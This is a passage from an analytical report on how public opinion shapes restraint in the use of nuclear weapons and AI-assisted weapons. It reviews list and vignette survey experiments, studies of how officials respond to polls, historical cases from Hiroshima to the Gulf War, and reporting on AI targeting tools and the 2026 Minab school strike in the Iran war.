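Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With typical answers, the margin of error on the 55% would be about 11 points, compared with 4 points for a direct question to 500 people. Anyone who agrees with all four statements also loses that privacy, because answering "four" reveals their view on each one.

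In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Putin, within 10 points of the direct answers. Soon after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub found that 68% of their online respondents said they supported the war when asked directly, but they estimated support at only 53% using a list experiment. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 points.

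These gaps may be overestimates. When Frye's team repeated its work between 2020 and 2022, Putin seemed 10 to 20 points less popular than in ordinary polls. But tests with harmless statements showed that people tend to undercount on longer lists, which would make any opinion look rarer than it is. The team concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. None of these studies asked about nuclear weapons, so they can't be used to correct the figures on nuclear use.

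### Can an autocrat ignore the public?

In 2023, President Zelensky of Ukraine argued that the Kremlin would not use nuclear weapons because it feared losing the support of Russian society. Starchak disagrees in *Russians Will Accept Nuclear Doomsday*. He points out that Russians did not protest in large, sustained numbers over the invasion, the draft or the deaths of soldiers, and he expects the same after a nuclear strike. Only 12% of Russians were willing to consider protesting, and those who do protest risk heavy fines and prison.

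Recent polls give his view some support. Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в ноябре 2026 года* (2026) found that 68% of Russians wanted peace talks in November 2026 and 25% wanted to keep fighting. Yet 71% supported the army's actions, so at least 39% both wanted talks and supported the army. Many Russians apparently want the war to end but don't blame the government for continuing it. They might also dislike a nuclear strike but do nothing about it.

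Smetana and Onderco think public opinion matters more than this. The Kremlin polls the public constantly, and Putin hesitated to order a mobilization in the first year of the war, probably because he feared a backlash. But he did order one in September 2022, so the public's reluctance seems only to have delayed the decision.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that many autocrats answer to powerful insiders rather than voters. A ruling party or a group of generals can remove a leader who fights badly or backs down. A dictator who controls the security services and appointments has much less to fear. If she is right, surveys of the Russian public are a poor guide to what restrains Putin, because the opinions that matter are those of insiders, who don't answer polls.

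Public opinion can also push leaders toward force. Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в сентябре 2026 года* (2026) reports that in September 2026 most Russians said they would support Putin if he ended the war that week, but only a third would if it meant returning annexed territory. In the 2024 experiment, 72% rejected a nuclear strike even to avoid losing Crimea. A Russian leader facing defeat in Crimea might therefore have to choose between two unpopular options, losing the territory or using nuclear weapons, and nobody has asked Russians which they would punish more.

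Chinese leaders face similar pressure over Taiwan. Qi (2021) argues that popular nationalism helps the government justify its policies but could also force it to act when it would rather not. Jessica Chen Weiss argues that the government uses this danger when bargaining with other countries. It allowed protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the protests made concessions look risky at home. It prevented protests in 2001, when it wanted to calm a dispute over a collision with an American spy plane.

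The tactic may not work well on foreign publics. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes research on how people in the region react to Chinese public opinion in a crisis. Nationalist anger made China's threats of economic punishment more convincing, but was more likely to provoke people than to deter them. Many thought China was less willing to use force after it had publicized the crisis.

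### When only one side has to answer to its public

Suppose voters in one country would punish their government for using a weapon, while the enemy's government could use it without consequences at home. The enemy would have more freedom on the battlefield, and its threats to use the weapon would be more credible. But its promises of restraint would be harder to believe, and an opponent that distrusted them might strike early or refuse a deal.

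The imbalance might not last, because voters who restrained their government at the start of a war could drop their objections once the enemy used the weapon, much as British support for reprisals grew during the Blitz. An autocrat who foresaw this would have a reason to hold back, regardless of what their own public thought.

The surveys give little reason to think that democratic publics are more restrained about nuclear weapons. Any imbalance in restraint between democracies and non-democracies would come mainly from institutions, such as elections and a free press, that let people punish their leaders. Public opinion may add to the imbalance for autonomous weapons, since Chinese respondents support them more than Americans do.

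## Do answers about imagined wars predict what people would accept in real ones?

Researchers can't run experiments with real nuclear wars, so most of the evidence on weapons restraint comes from surveys in which people read a short text at home. The external validity of these findings is how far they hold outside the survey, in this case in a real war. A survey can be wrong about the level of support, the effect of a fact such as danger to soldiers, or both.

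### How imagined wars differ from real ones

Respondents usually have no personal stake in the war they read about. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Ideas of Victory Diversify and Expand as Russia's War Drags On* cites a March 2026 survey in which 82% of Ukrainians had lost a friend or acquaintance and 33% had lost a family member. Americans reading about an invented war with Iran have lost nobody in it, and probably feel little of the fear or anger that a real one would cause. This could bias their answers in either direction. They might want revenge less than they would if they were grieving and angry, but they might also sound tougher because they will never have to live with the result.

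Vignettes also present outcomes as certain. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, a nuclear strike on Mashhad would end the war and prevent all further American deaths. A real president would have only a forecast, which advisers might dispute. If people thought the strike had an even chance of working, they would expect it to save an average of 10,000 soldiers instead of 20,000. If they responded to that average as other groups in the study responded to stated numbers, support for the smaller strike would be about 37% instead of 46%.

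Certainty about the full civilian death toll probably has the opposite effect and may make respondents more restrained than they would be in a real war. They read that the strike would kill at least 100,000 Iranians, but a government at war might call the target military and give a much lower number. British ministers did something similar when the Royal Air Force was bombing German city centers.

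Leaving out options is more likely to inflate support for force. When Sagan and Valentino offered a peace deal, support for the nuclear strike on Iran fell by about 16 points. Giving only one side's argument biases answers toward that side, and many early experiments gave only the military case for a weapon.

### Does it matter that people know the war is invented?

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues reran the Al Qaeda experiment from *Atomic Aversion* with 4,462 Americans in 2019. As in the original, people were more willing to use nuclear weapons when the conventional strike had a 45% chance of success than when it had a 90% chance. Telling respondents explicitly that the situation was hypothetical didn't significantly change this effect. Neither did replacing Syria with an unnamed country, an invented one called Malaguay, or Bolivia, which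 the researchers chose because it didn't fit the story.

The nuclear experiment compared people who read that the attack was hypothetical with people who weren't told this but could easily have guessed. The result is good evidence that calling the attack hypothetical doesn't change people's answers. But the researchers never told anyone that the attack was real, so the experiment can't show how people would answer if they believed a strike was imminent.

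The original's long news story produced a smaller effect than a shortened version, though in the same direction. People who read the long one were also less likely to remember how well the weapons were supposed to work. In a real crisis, that fact would compete with far more information than any vignette contains, so short vignettes probably exaggerate how much a single fact changes people's minds.

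### Do respondents say what researchers want to hear?

Respondents might also guess what a study is testing and try to confirm it, a problem called experimenter demand. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them the hypothesis in advance. If respondents were trying to please researchers, knowing the hypothesis should have made the effects larger, but it didn't.

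The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for giving answers that supported the hypothesis. One of the experiments tested whether people are less willing to attack a country described as a democracy. The bonus increased the effect of that description by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but the researchers found no such increase in samples from a commercial survey company. Some respondents can evidently produce the expected result when paid to, but there is little sign that they do so otherwise. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson 2026), a recent review, also concludes that the likely impact of such behavior is limited.

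Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it, and the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that demand effects are rare only because people don't read carefully. Inattention also makes real effects look smaller, since people who skip the sentence containing the treatment answer as if they were in the control group.

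These tests also do not rule out that people adjust their answers to seem decent. Someone who does not know or care what a researcher hopes to find may still hesitate to say that they would burn a city.

### Comparing surveys with real decisions

The best test of a survey experiment is to compare its results with what people do or think when the same thing happens in real life. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, did this with an April 2007 government warning that Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, was in financial trouble. Shortly before the announcement, they told some respondents in two national samples the main facts, including that Medicare would run out of money before Social Security, the public pension program. They measured opinion again after the real warning had been in the news.

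The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column compares the change among people likely to have seen the news with the change among everyone else.

| Outcome | Survey experiment | Real warning, whole sample | Real warning, people likely to have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew Medicare would run short first, sample 1 | +15 | −2 | +13 |
| Knew this, sample 2 | +22 | +3 | +9 |
| Believed Medicare was in crisis, sample 1 | +11 | 0 | +8 |
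| Had no confidence in future benefits, sample 2 | +4 | 0 | −6 |

The real warning had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. Barabas and Jerit conclude that people who saw the news did learn from it, but the evidence is weak. They used a lenient one-sided test, and neither gain in knowledge would be statistically significant under the usual two-sided test. The effects on beliefs are even less certain.

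The first sample also shows how earlier news can hide an effect. About 47% of its control group already knew the right answer, compared with 35% in the second sample, and people in the first sample learned less from the survey text. Similarly, people who already believe that drones save soldiers' lives won't change their answers when a vignette mentions it.

The Medicare comparison is probably too pessimistic for a nuclear strike, because hardly anyone could miss a nuclear explosion, whereas the researchers counted 54 news stories about the Medicare warning in five weeks. But people could easily miss the details that experiments vary. During the Iraq War, many Americans didn't know how many American soldiers had died, and few voters would learn the error rate of an autonomous drone.

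### Swiss voters and German employers

A more encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some towns voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave similar descriptions of invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same towns and compared their answers with the real votes.

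In the votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A conjoint experiment that showed applicants in pairs reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Across the 21 effects that the researchers compared, its estimates differed from the real ones by an average of 2 points. But it underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting 21% when the true figure was 37%.

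Short texts about one applicant at a time looked most like the real leaflets but did much worse, showing no clear penalty for any nationality. Respondents seem to have paid less attention to them, since 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the paired conjoint. The Iran experiments also first showed people one story at a time, so inattention may have weakened the effects they measured. That would partly offset the exaggeration that Barabas and Jerit found, but neither study can show which error would be larger in questions about war.

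The Swiss test was also unusually favorable, because voters had made their real decisions after reading a short list of facts, much as survey respondents do. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got a more worrying result from German employers. They sent fictitious applications to 3,002 real apprenticeship vacancies. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it.

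Applicants with Turkish names were 7 points less likely to get a real invitation than those with German names, but the survey showed no difference. Employers may have been hiding their prejudice in the survey, but they also misreported how they respond to education. They were 5 points less likely to invite applicants who had dropped out of college than those who had never gone, while in reality the dropouts did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. The mismatch remained when the researchers included only employers who took part in both studies.

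The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, although the mix of applicants differed slightly. So surveys don't always get effects right and levels wrong. Finding no effect may mean little when the subject is embarrassing. Lushenko's team found that changing a target's race or skin color didn't raise Americans' support for drone strikes, but a survey of German employers would also have found no discrimination against Turkish names.

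In both countries, people treated outsiders worse in real life than in the survey. That is some reason to suspect that surveys also overstate how much people care about foreign civilians in wartime. It is only indirect evidence, because turning down an applicant is very different from supporting an attack that kills thousands of people.

### What people say during a war

Surveys taken during wars give more direct evidence, but they rarely repeat questions asked before the fighting started. The two Russian surveys by Smetana and Onderco asked nearly the same questions in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024, during the war. Support for a nuclear strike on a NATO base barely changed. But both surveys asked about an imagined war with NATO, and most Russians in 2024 weren't under attack.

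In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024), in *At any cost*, ran a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians, whose country was already at war, on how it should respond to Russia's invasion. The strategies differed in their political and territorial outcomes, the number of civilians and soldiers who would die, and the likelihood of a nuclear attack. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, respondents rejected concessions to Russia regardless of the expected deaths or nuclear risk, and 79% opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

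People in Western countries, by contrast, usually support wars less as the losses grow. The Ukrainian result suggests that experiments on distant wars could overstate how much casualties would matter to people whose own country was under attack. But it can't show that living through attacks caused the difference, because Ukrainians were also judging a war for their independence. Americans might be just as unwilling to bargain if surveyed about a foreign army in Washington.

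The researchers repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people from mostly the same places. Ukrainians still categorically rejected Russian control, according to *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, but they had become less opposed to neutrality and to giving up territory. Some positions that had seemed absolute in the first months of the war had therefore weakened, which suggests that a single wartime survey can be as poor a guide as a peacetime one to what people will accept later in a war.

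Both Ukrainian studies measured what people would fight for rather than which weapons they would use. They don't show whether a public that refuses to surrender would accept any weapon that helps it win, or would insist on fighting within the law because it sees its cause as just.

Gelpi and Assaf report that in an American poll from March 2004, when the war in Iraq was going badly, 60% said the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and 21% said it should never use them. Only 18% were open to using them first. These answers look far more restrained than those to the Iran scenario, but respondents were asked about general policy and weren't told that nuclear weapons would save any soldiers. The poll suggests that support for restraint can survive an unsuccessful war, but we can't tell from it what Americans would have said if their generals had asked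 for a nuclear strike.

### Would real war make people harsher or more restrained?

The main reason to expect harsher attitudes in a real war is what happened in past ones. American opposition to poison gas fell as losses in the Pacific mounted, and Europeans became more willing to use nuclear weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. Israelis, who have lived through repeated wars, were the most willing of four nations to target civilians, though other national differences could explain that. In a real war, people would also see their own soldiers' funerals on the news, and many would rally behind a leader who had already ordered an attack.

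Gelpi and Assaf explain why surveys could instead overstate people's willingness to abandon restraint. Breaking a norm in a hypothetical scenario can be a safe way to express anger, and some people may back away when their answer could have real consequences. In a real war, they might also see pictures of burned children, and vivid descriptions of victims lower support for a nuclear attack. Fear of escalation is another restraint that a vignette can't fully reproduce, and it may help explain why most Americans opposed using the atom bomb in Korea.

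The two sets of evidence are compatible if the surveys' error depends on the enemy and on what people see of the war. Surveys probably understate support for harsh methods when a country is suffering heavy losses, its enemy can't retaliate in kind, and its news mostly shows its own dead. They may overstate support when escalation is a serious danger or when the public can see what the weapon does to civilians. This judgment rests on a few wars, and no experiment has tested it.

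### Which results deserve the most trust?

The direction of an effect is usually the most reliable result, especially when different researchers have found it using different scenarios. People become more willing to use a weapon when it protects more of their soldiers or works better than the alternatives, and the wartime polls on gas are consistent with this. The size of an effect is less certain, and exact percentages are the least reliable. Surveys inflate effects by making people pay attention to the factor being tested, while careless reading and earlier news coverage shrink them.

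In Slovic's experiment, 45.9% of respondents chose the smaller nuclear strike when 20,000 soldiers were at stake. If that figure were wrong by 16 points, as the Swiss survey was, true support could be as low as 30% or as high as 62%, so we can't tell whether most Americans would accept the strike. But support was 25 points higher with 20,000 soldiers at stake than with 100. Even if a real war halved that effect, heavy losses would still raise support by about 12 points.

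## Does public opinion constrain leaders' choice of weapons?

Surveys can measure what voters would accept, but a president or prime minister may choose a weapon without asking them. Public opinion can still affect the choice if leaders learn what the public wants and come to want it too, or if they disagree but give in because they fear losing the next election. Often nobody has polled people on the decision at hand, so leaders have to guess how voters would react. Leaders who expect a bad reaction can act in secret or misdescribe what they are doing, as British ministers did when the RAF began aiming at German city centers.

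Real cases rarely show which of these happened, because leaders and voters can agree for separate reasons. In March 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was reluctant to get involved in the war with Iran, and Chatham House's *Starmer’s handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) noted that most voters felt the same way. But Britain also had a stretched defense budget and a recent defense review that named Russia as the immediate threat, so Starmer might have been reluctant regardless of what voters thought. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving decision-makers different information about public opinion and comparing their answers.

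### What Israeli legislators did with a poll

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested this on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists came through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some escaped back into Lebanon. The government was considering sending special forces and planes to attack the terrorists' bases, and the security establishment was divided. Legislators read either that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack and citizens were demonstrating for it, or that more than 75% opposed it and citizens were demonstrating against it.

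Legislators in the study were more willing to attack when the public was in favor. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 87 people took part, 30% of those the researchers could contact, and 43% of the participants had been ministers or deputy ministers. Few experiments have reached people so close to real decisions about war. But because the sample was small, the study is better evidence that public opinion mattered than of how much it mattered.

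Fear of losing an election can't easily explain the whole result, because the survey was anonymous and three-quarters of the participants no longer sat in parliament. Some may have adopted the public's view or thought that a democracy should follow it. Others probably answered as they would have in office, because the participants also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage. They were asked how likely a government would be to drop in the polls, struggle to pass other policies, lose seats or fall if it went to war against the public's wishes, and if it refused a war the public wanted.

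Because every participant read about either strong public support or strong public opposition, the experiment can't show whether opposition restrained legislators or support encouraged them.

Politicians elsewhere also seem to adopt the public's views. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that information about public opinion affected the foreign policy preferences of British members of parliament. In Belgium, researchers told a random half of a group of Dutch-speaking members of parliament what voters thought about a policy issue, and those told revised both their positions and their plans for acting on the issue.

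Voters can't remove military officers, so officers have less to fear from public opinion than elected leaders do. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked whether public opinion still sways the advice officers give civilian leaders on using force. Other scholars cite his work for the argument that public opinion can influence policy through unelected officials. This would matter a great deal for the choice of weapons, because officers draw up the options from which a president chooses and may leave out those they expect to cause an outcry.

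### Telling officials that the public wants a nuclear strike

These experiments were about whether to fight or about policy in general. *Atomic Responsiveness*, by Smetana and colleagues, applied the method to nuclear weapons. Its participants were British members of parliament and American and British government employees in policy roles. In three scenarios, the researchers varied what they told participants about public support for nuclear strikes. The table gives the results as Peace Research Center Prague reports them.

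| Scenario | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|
| Iran has used chemical weapons, and the participants' country could respond with nuclear weapons | Participants were more willing to endorse a nuclear strike and more likely to believe their country would launch one |
| North Korea has used a nuclear weapon, and the participants' country could retaliate in kind | It influenced British officials, but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians |
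| India and Pakistan are in a nuclear conflict | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible |

The Iran result is the most important for weapons restraint. Iran had no nuclear weapons in the scenario, so the participants' own government would have been the first to use one. Senior officials are usually more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons first, and public support appears to weaken that reluctance.

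In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, Sukin suggested that military strategy and doctrine may drive decisions once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. If so, the public could help prevent the first nuclear strike in a war but do little to prevent the second. This is plausible, but polls may instead have less effect after a nuclear attack because many officials have already made up their minds about whether their country should retaliate. The contrast between British and American officials is also uncertain because the groups are small.

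The study may also lack information equivalence. An official who reads that most of the public wants a nuclear strike might infer that the chemical attack was unusually horrific, or that the government has made a strong case for striking back. Some of what looks like deference to voters would then be a reaction to imagining a worse attack. The Knesset experiment was less prone to this problem because its scenario gave the military arguments on both sides.

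"Atomic Responsiveness" appeared in November 2025 and led to an argument on social media with Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Peace Research Center Prague then published Eblenkamp's critique and a reply by Stephen Herzog, one of the article's four authors, in a series of policy briefs responding to the article. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discussed the study's design and interpretation and what democratic debate means for restraint and the nuclear taboo. He also argued that researchers and activists should keep analysis separate from advocacy.

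If officials respond to public opinion, publishing polls could influence their decisions. A headline saying that most Americans would approve of bombing an Iranian city could make some officials more willing to recommend it, much as Carpenter and colleagues found with the public. But ICAN could also take some encouragement from the study, because officials could also respond if the public turned against nuclear weapons. Sukin thinks that education and messages reinforcing the norm could help restrain leaders.

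The same responsiveness makes a permissive public dangerous. Democratic control makes a government more cautious when voters are more cautious than their leaders, but in the 2015 Iran scenario, an adviser who opposed the nuclear strike would have had to argue against public opinion. The India result complicates this, because a hawkish public may help deter an enemy by making its government's threats more believable, while also making the government more likely to carry them out.

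### Would voters punish a president for not using the bomb?

A leader who has threatened to use nuclear weapons may face additional pressure. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, added that the American people would "demand vengeance". Neither mentioned nuclear weapons. American governments have long preferred this vagueness, which they call calculated ambiguity.

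In a 2000 article, Scott Sagan warned that threatening to use nuclear weapons to deter an attack could create a "commitment trap". If the enemy attacked anyway, the president might feel compelled to carry out the threat to avoid looking weak, even without having wanted to use nuclear weapons before. The argument resembles James Fearon's theory of audience costs, the approval that leaders lose at home when they make a threat and then back down.

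Researchers tested the commitment trap on 1,001 American adults recruited through Prolific. Everyone read a social media post in which a fictional President Smith said North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the American response would be devastating and that all military options were on the table. The third also read an explicit threat to strike back with nuclear weapons. Two days later in the story, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president then ordered either a nuclear or a conventional response, and respondents said whether they approved of how he handled the crisis.

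The researchers could then measure the audience cost directly:

audience cost = approval of a conventional response after no threat − approval of a conventional response after a nuclear threat

The president lost approval for responding conventionally if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. After a vague threat, the loss was indistinguishable from zero, and people approved less of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike.

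The experiment is good evidence that Americans wouldn't force a president to follow a vague threat with a nuclear attack, but weaker evidence that they would punish one who did. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so respondents may have disliked the nuclear response because they feared retaliation, and they might have been more forgiving about a strike on a country like Iraq. Also, when the president in the story didn't use nuclear weapons, he still launched a conventional attack, which probably made the missing nuclear strike easier to accept for people who wanted revenge for the dead soldiers.

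A president who believes that voters would punish a retreat might feel compelled to carry out a threat, even if voters would not actually punish one. Bush apparently did not feel compelled. Baker wrote in his memoirs that the president had decided before the war not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Baker had warned of a vengeful public to frighten Iraq, and the threat was never tested because Iraq did not use chemical weapons against American troops.

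### Elections are a blunt instrument

Voters may also influence the choice of weapons earlier, when they elect leaders. Tomz and colleagues asked Israelis to choose between pairs of invented political parties, which differed at random in their security, economic and religious policies and in traits such as the leader's experience. In a similar experiment, Americans chose between candidates. In both countries, security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's or party leader's gender or experience.

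This is evidence that security policy can win or lose votes, but the Israeli survey described it only on a scale from dovish to hawkish. A voter who prefers a hawk may not support a nuclear strike, and few candidates say in advance which weapons they would use. In a real election, security also competes with other news for voters' attention, whereas the survey showed it to them in a short table.

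Leaders don't always lose votes by taking an unpopular position. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, argues that presidential candidates sometimes adopt unpopular foreign policies because those policies convey attractive personal qualities. He supports this with a survey experiment, archival evidence from campaigns and data on three decades of presidential voting. A president who knew that most voters opposed a weapon could therefore still expect to gain from using it, by looking strong. A president could also gain from refusing to use a popular weapon, if the refusal looked calm or principled.

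The timing of elections also weakens the threat of punishment. After a government uses a weapon, voters may have to wait years for an election, and by then the result of the war may matter more to them than how their side fought it. An American president in a second term can't run again.

### Leaders guess, and sometimes guess wrong

Because elections come late, much of the public's influence depends on what leaders expect people to think. Those expectations can be badly wrong. Researchers compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign policy leaders and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the leaders consistently underestimated public support for an active American role in the world. In a follow-up experiment, leaders' estimates of public opinion were less accurate than ordinary citizens'.

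Officials can misjudge public opinion even when polls are available, since they may dismiss polls that contradict their picture of the public. According to Cori Dauber, the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia after American soldiers were killed in Mogadishu in 1993 because officials assumed that the public would turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed that Americans were far more willing to continue it than the White House believed. Richard Sobel gives a similar account of the decision not to send peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1992, when officials worried about public opposition even though polls showed fairly high support.

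In both cases, the government was more constrained by what it believed the public wanted than it would have been by the public's actual views. The surveys covered issues such as climate agreements and sending troops to stop a genocide, so they don't show whether leaders would overestimate or underestimate public opposition to a nuclear strike. If leaders expected revulsion that most voters wouldn't feel, the mistake would favor restraint, but a single well-publicized poll might correct it.

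On many weapons questions, leaders don't need to guess how the public will react, because few voters are paying attention. American nuclear bombs have stayed in Europe for decades even though large parts of the public in host countries dislike them and many parties oppose them. One explanation is that voters rarely consider hosting the bombs an important issue, which leaves the decision to ministry officials. Germany was already hosting bombs at Büchel when public opinion on them changed a great deal after Russia invaded Ukraine.

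Secrecy weakens public constraint more than inattention does, because people can't object to a plan they don't know about. Sterre van Buuren (2025) argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons policy escapes democratic control under every strategy she examines, though some strategies make the problem worse than others. The political scientist Sarah Maxey likewise thinks the main danger to American democracy comes from leaders who misuse or bypass the public's consent, rather than from public opinion itself. A government that hides its use of a weapon is in one sense still responding to the public, since it would have no reason to hide it if it expected approval, but this doesn't help the people under attack.

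### What the record shows, from Hiroshima to the Gulf War

In Nina Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo, as Schwartz summarizes it, opposition to nuclear weapons can restrain leaders through their own consciences, opinion at home or opinion abroad. Tannenwald's evidence includes policymakers' private statements, polls, and the fact that the United States did not use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none. Historical records can sometimes separate the three influences, and they contain less about voters than one might expect.

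Public opinion about the atomic bomb could not have restrained President Truman in early August 1945, because the public didn't know the bomb existed. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. If the diary is accurate, Truman's conscience made him more restrained than the many Americans who told pollsters that September that they wished more bombs had been dropped. But Japan had also begun to offer its surrender, which may have influenced his decision.

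The Korean War provides better evidence that opinion mattered, but mostly opinion abroad. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the use of the bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb because of the state of world opinion at the time. He wanted to change that opinion, and the minutes record that he and President Eisenhower agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Most Americans had also opposed using the bomb in Korea in 1950, but Dulles was worried about opinion in other countries.

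Tannenwald considers Vietnam an important case because the Vietcong could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union and, from 1964, China could have done so on their behalf, so fear of retaliation may still have restrained the United States. Matthew Jones found that US officials also worried that people abroad would see them as racist if they used nuclear weapons against Asians again.

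One episode from Vietnam suggests that leaders feared a reaction at home. During the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in 1968, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a small secret group to study the use of nuclear weapons there. He wrote in his memoirs that officials in Washington told him to stop because they feared the press would find out. But a leak would have angered allies and members of Congress as well as voters, and he doesn't say in the memoir whose anger the officials feared most.

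Critics such as Schwartz doubt that public opinion has constrained leaders much. But the survey experiments they cite took place decades after the decisions Tannenwald studied, so the results can't show what Americans would have accepted in 1953 or 1968. The critics' case is stronger for a future war, though the prediction in NSC-68 that Americans would rally gives it some support for the early Cold War too.

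### Voters or insiders?

Voters may appear so rarely in these records because, as Elizabeth Saunders argues, democratic leaders deciding on war answer first to other elites, such as legislators, military commanders and cabinet members. These elites can block a president's other plans, resign in protest, or tell the public that a war is going badly. Most voters hear about a decision through them. A president who keeps the support of these elites can therefore often ignore public doubts, while one who loses it may soon face a hostile public too. Saunders cites Lyndon Johnson, who worked hard to keep his inner circle together as he escalated the war in Vietnam.

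Her argument makes democracies look somewhat more like the autocracies that Jessica Weeks describes, in which powerful insiders restrain the leader. The experiments on officials are compatible with her argument, because insiders whose views come partly from the public can pass on public preferences even to a president who doesn't follow polls. Insiders can also distort those preferences if they misjudge voters as badly as the foreign policy leaders in the paired surveys did.

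If Saunders is right, Logan's finding that American officers and strategists are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons is reassuring, and it outweighs the alarming results of most polls. But insiders' power varies with the decision. Johnson needed Congress to fund a long war and generals to run it. A nuclear strike takes minutes, and an American president can order one without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or senior military commanders.

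## How have publics and politicians reacted to AI in recent wars?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which survey researchers had used as a hypothetical enemy since 2015. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They used the Maven Smart System, which is a decision-support tool rather than an autonomous weapon. It runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets.

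The Trump administration advertised its use of AI in general terms but said less about particular systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and in March Admiral Brad Cooper, who was directing the war, praised a "variety of advanced AI tools" for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. In a court filing defending one of Elon Musk's data centers, the government acknowledged using his AI model Grok for strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*. Americans could therefore know that AI was helping to choose targets but had little chance to judge how much any one strike depended on it.

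### AI's part in the strike on Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials put the toll above 175. An initial military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Later, in June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

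The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of the evidence about AI comes from anonymous sources. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Maven then recommended the site as a target, and some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

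The mistake seems to predate the war. In a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should be removed. People working without AI could have used the same bad record. But Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, which gave people less time to notice the error. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. If these accounts are right, AI probably made the strike more likely but was not its original cause.

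### Letters, delays and an election

On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited press reports that investigators had submitted their work in April and that senior officials were still reviewing it. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, and the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

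If Bloomberg's sources are right, officials probably expected their party to lose votes over the findings. But they responded by delaying disclosure, which does not restrain future strikes.

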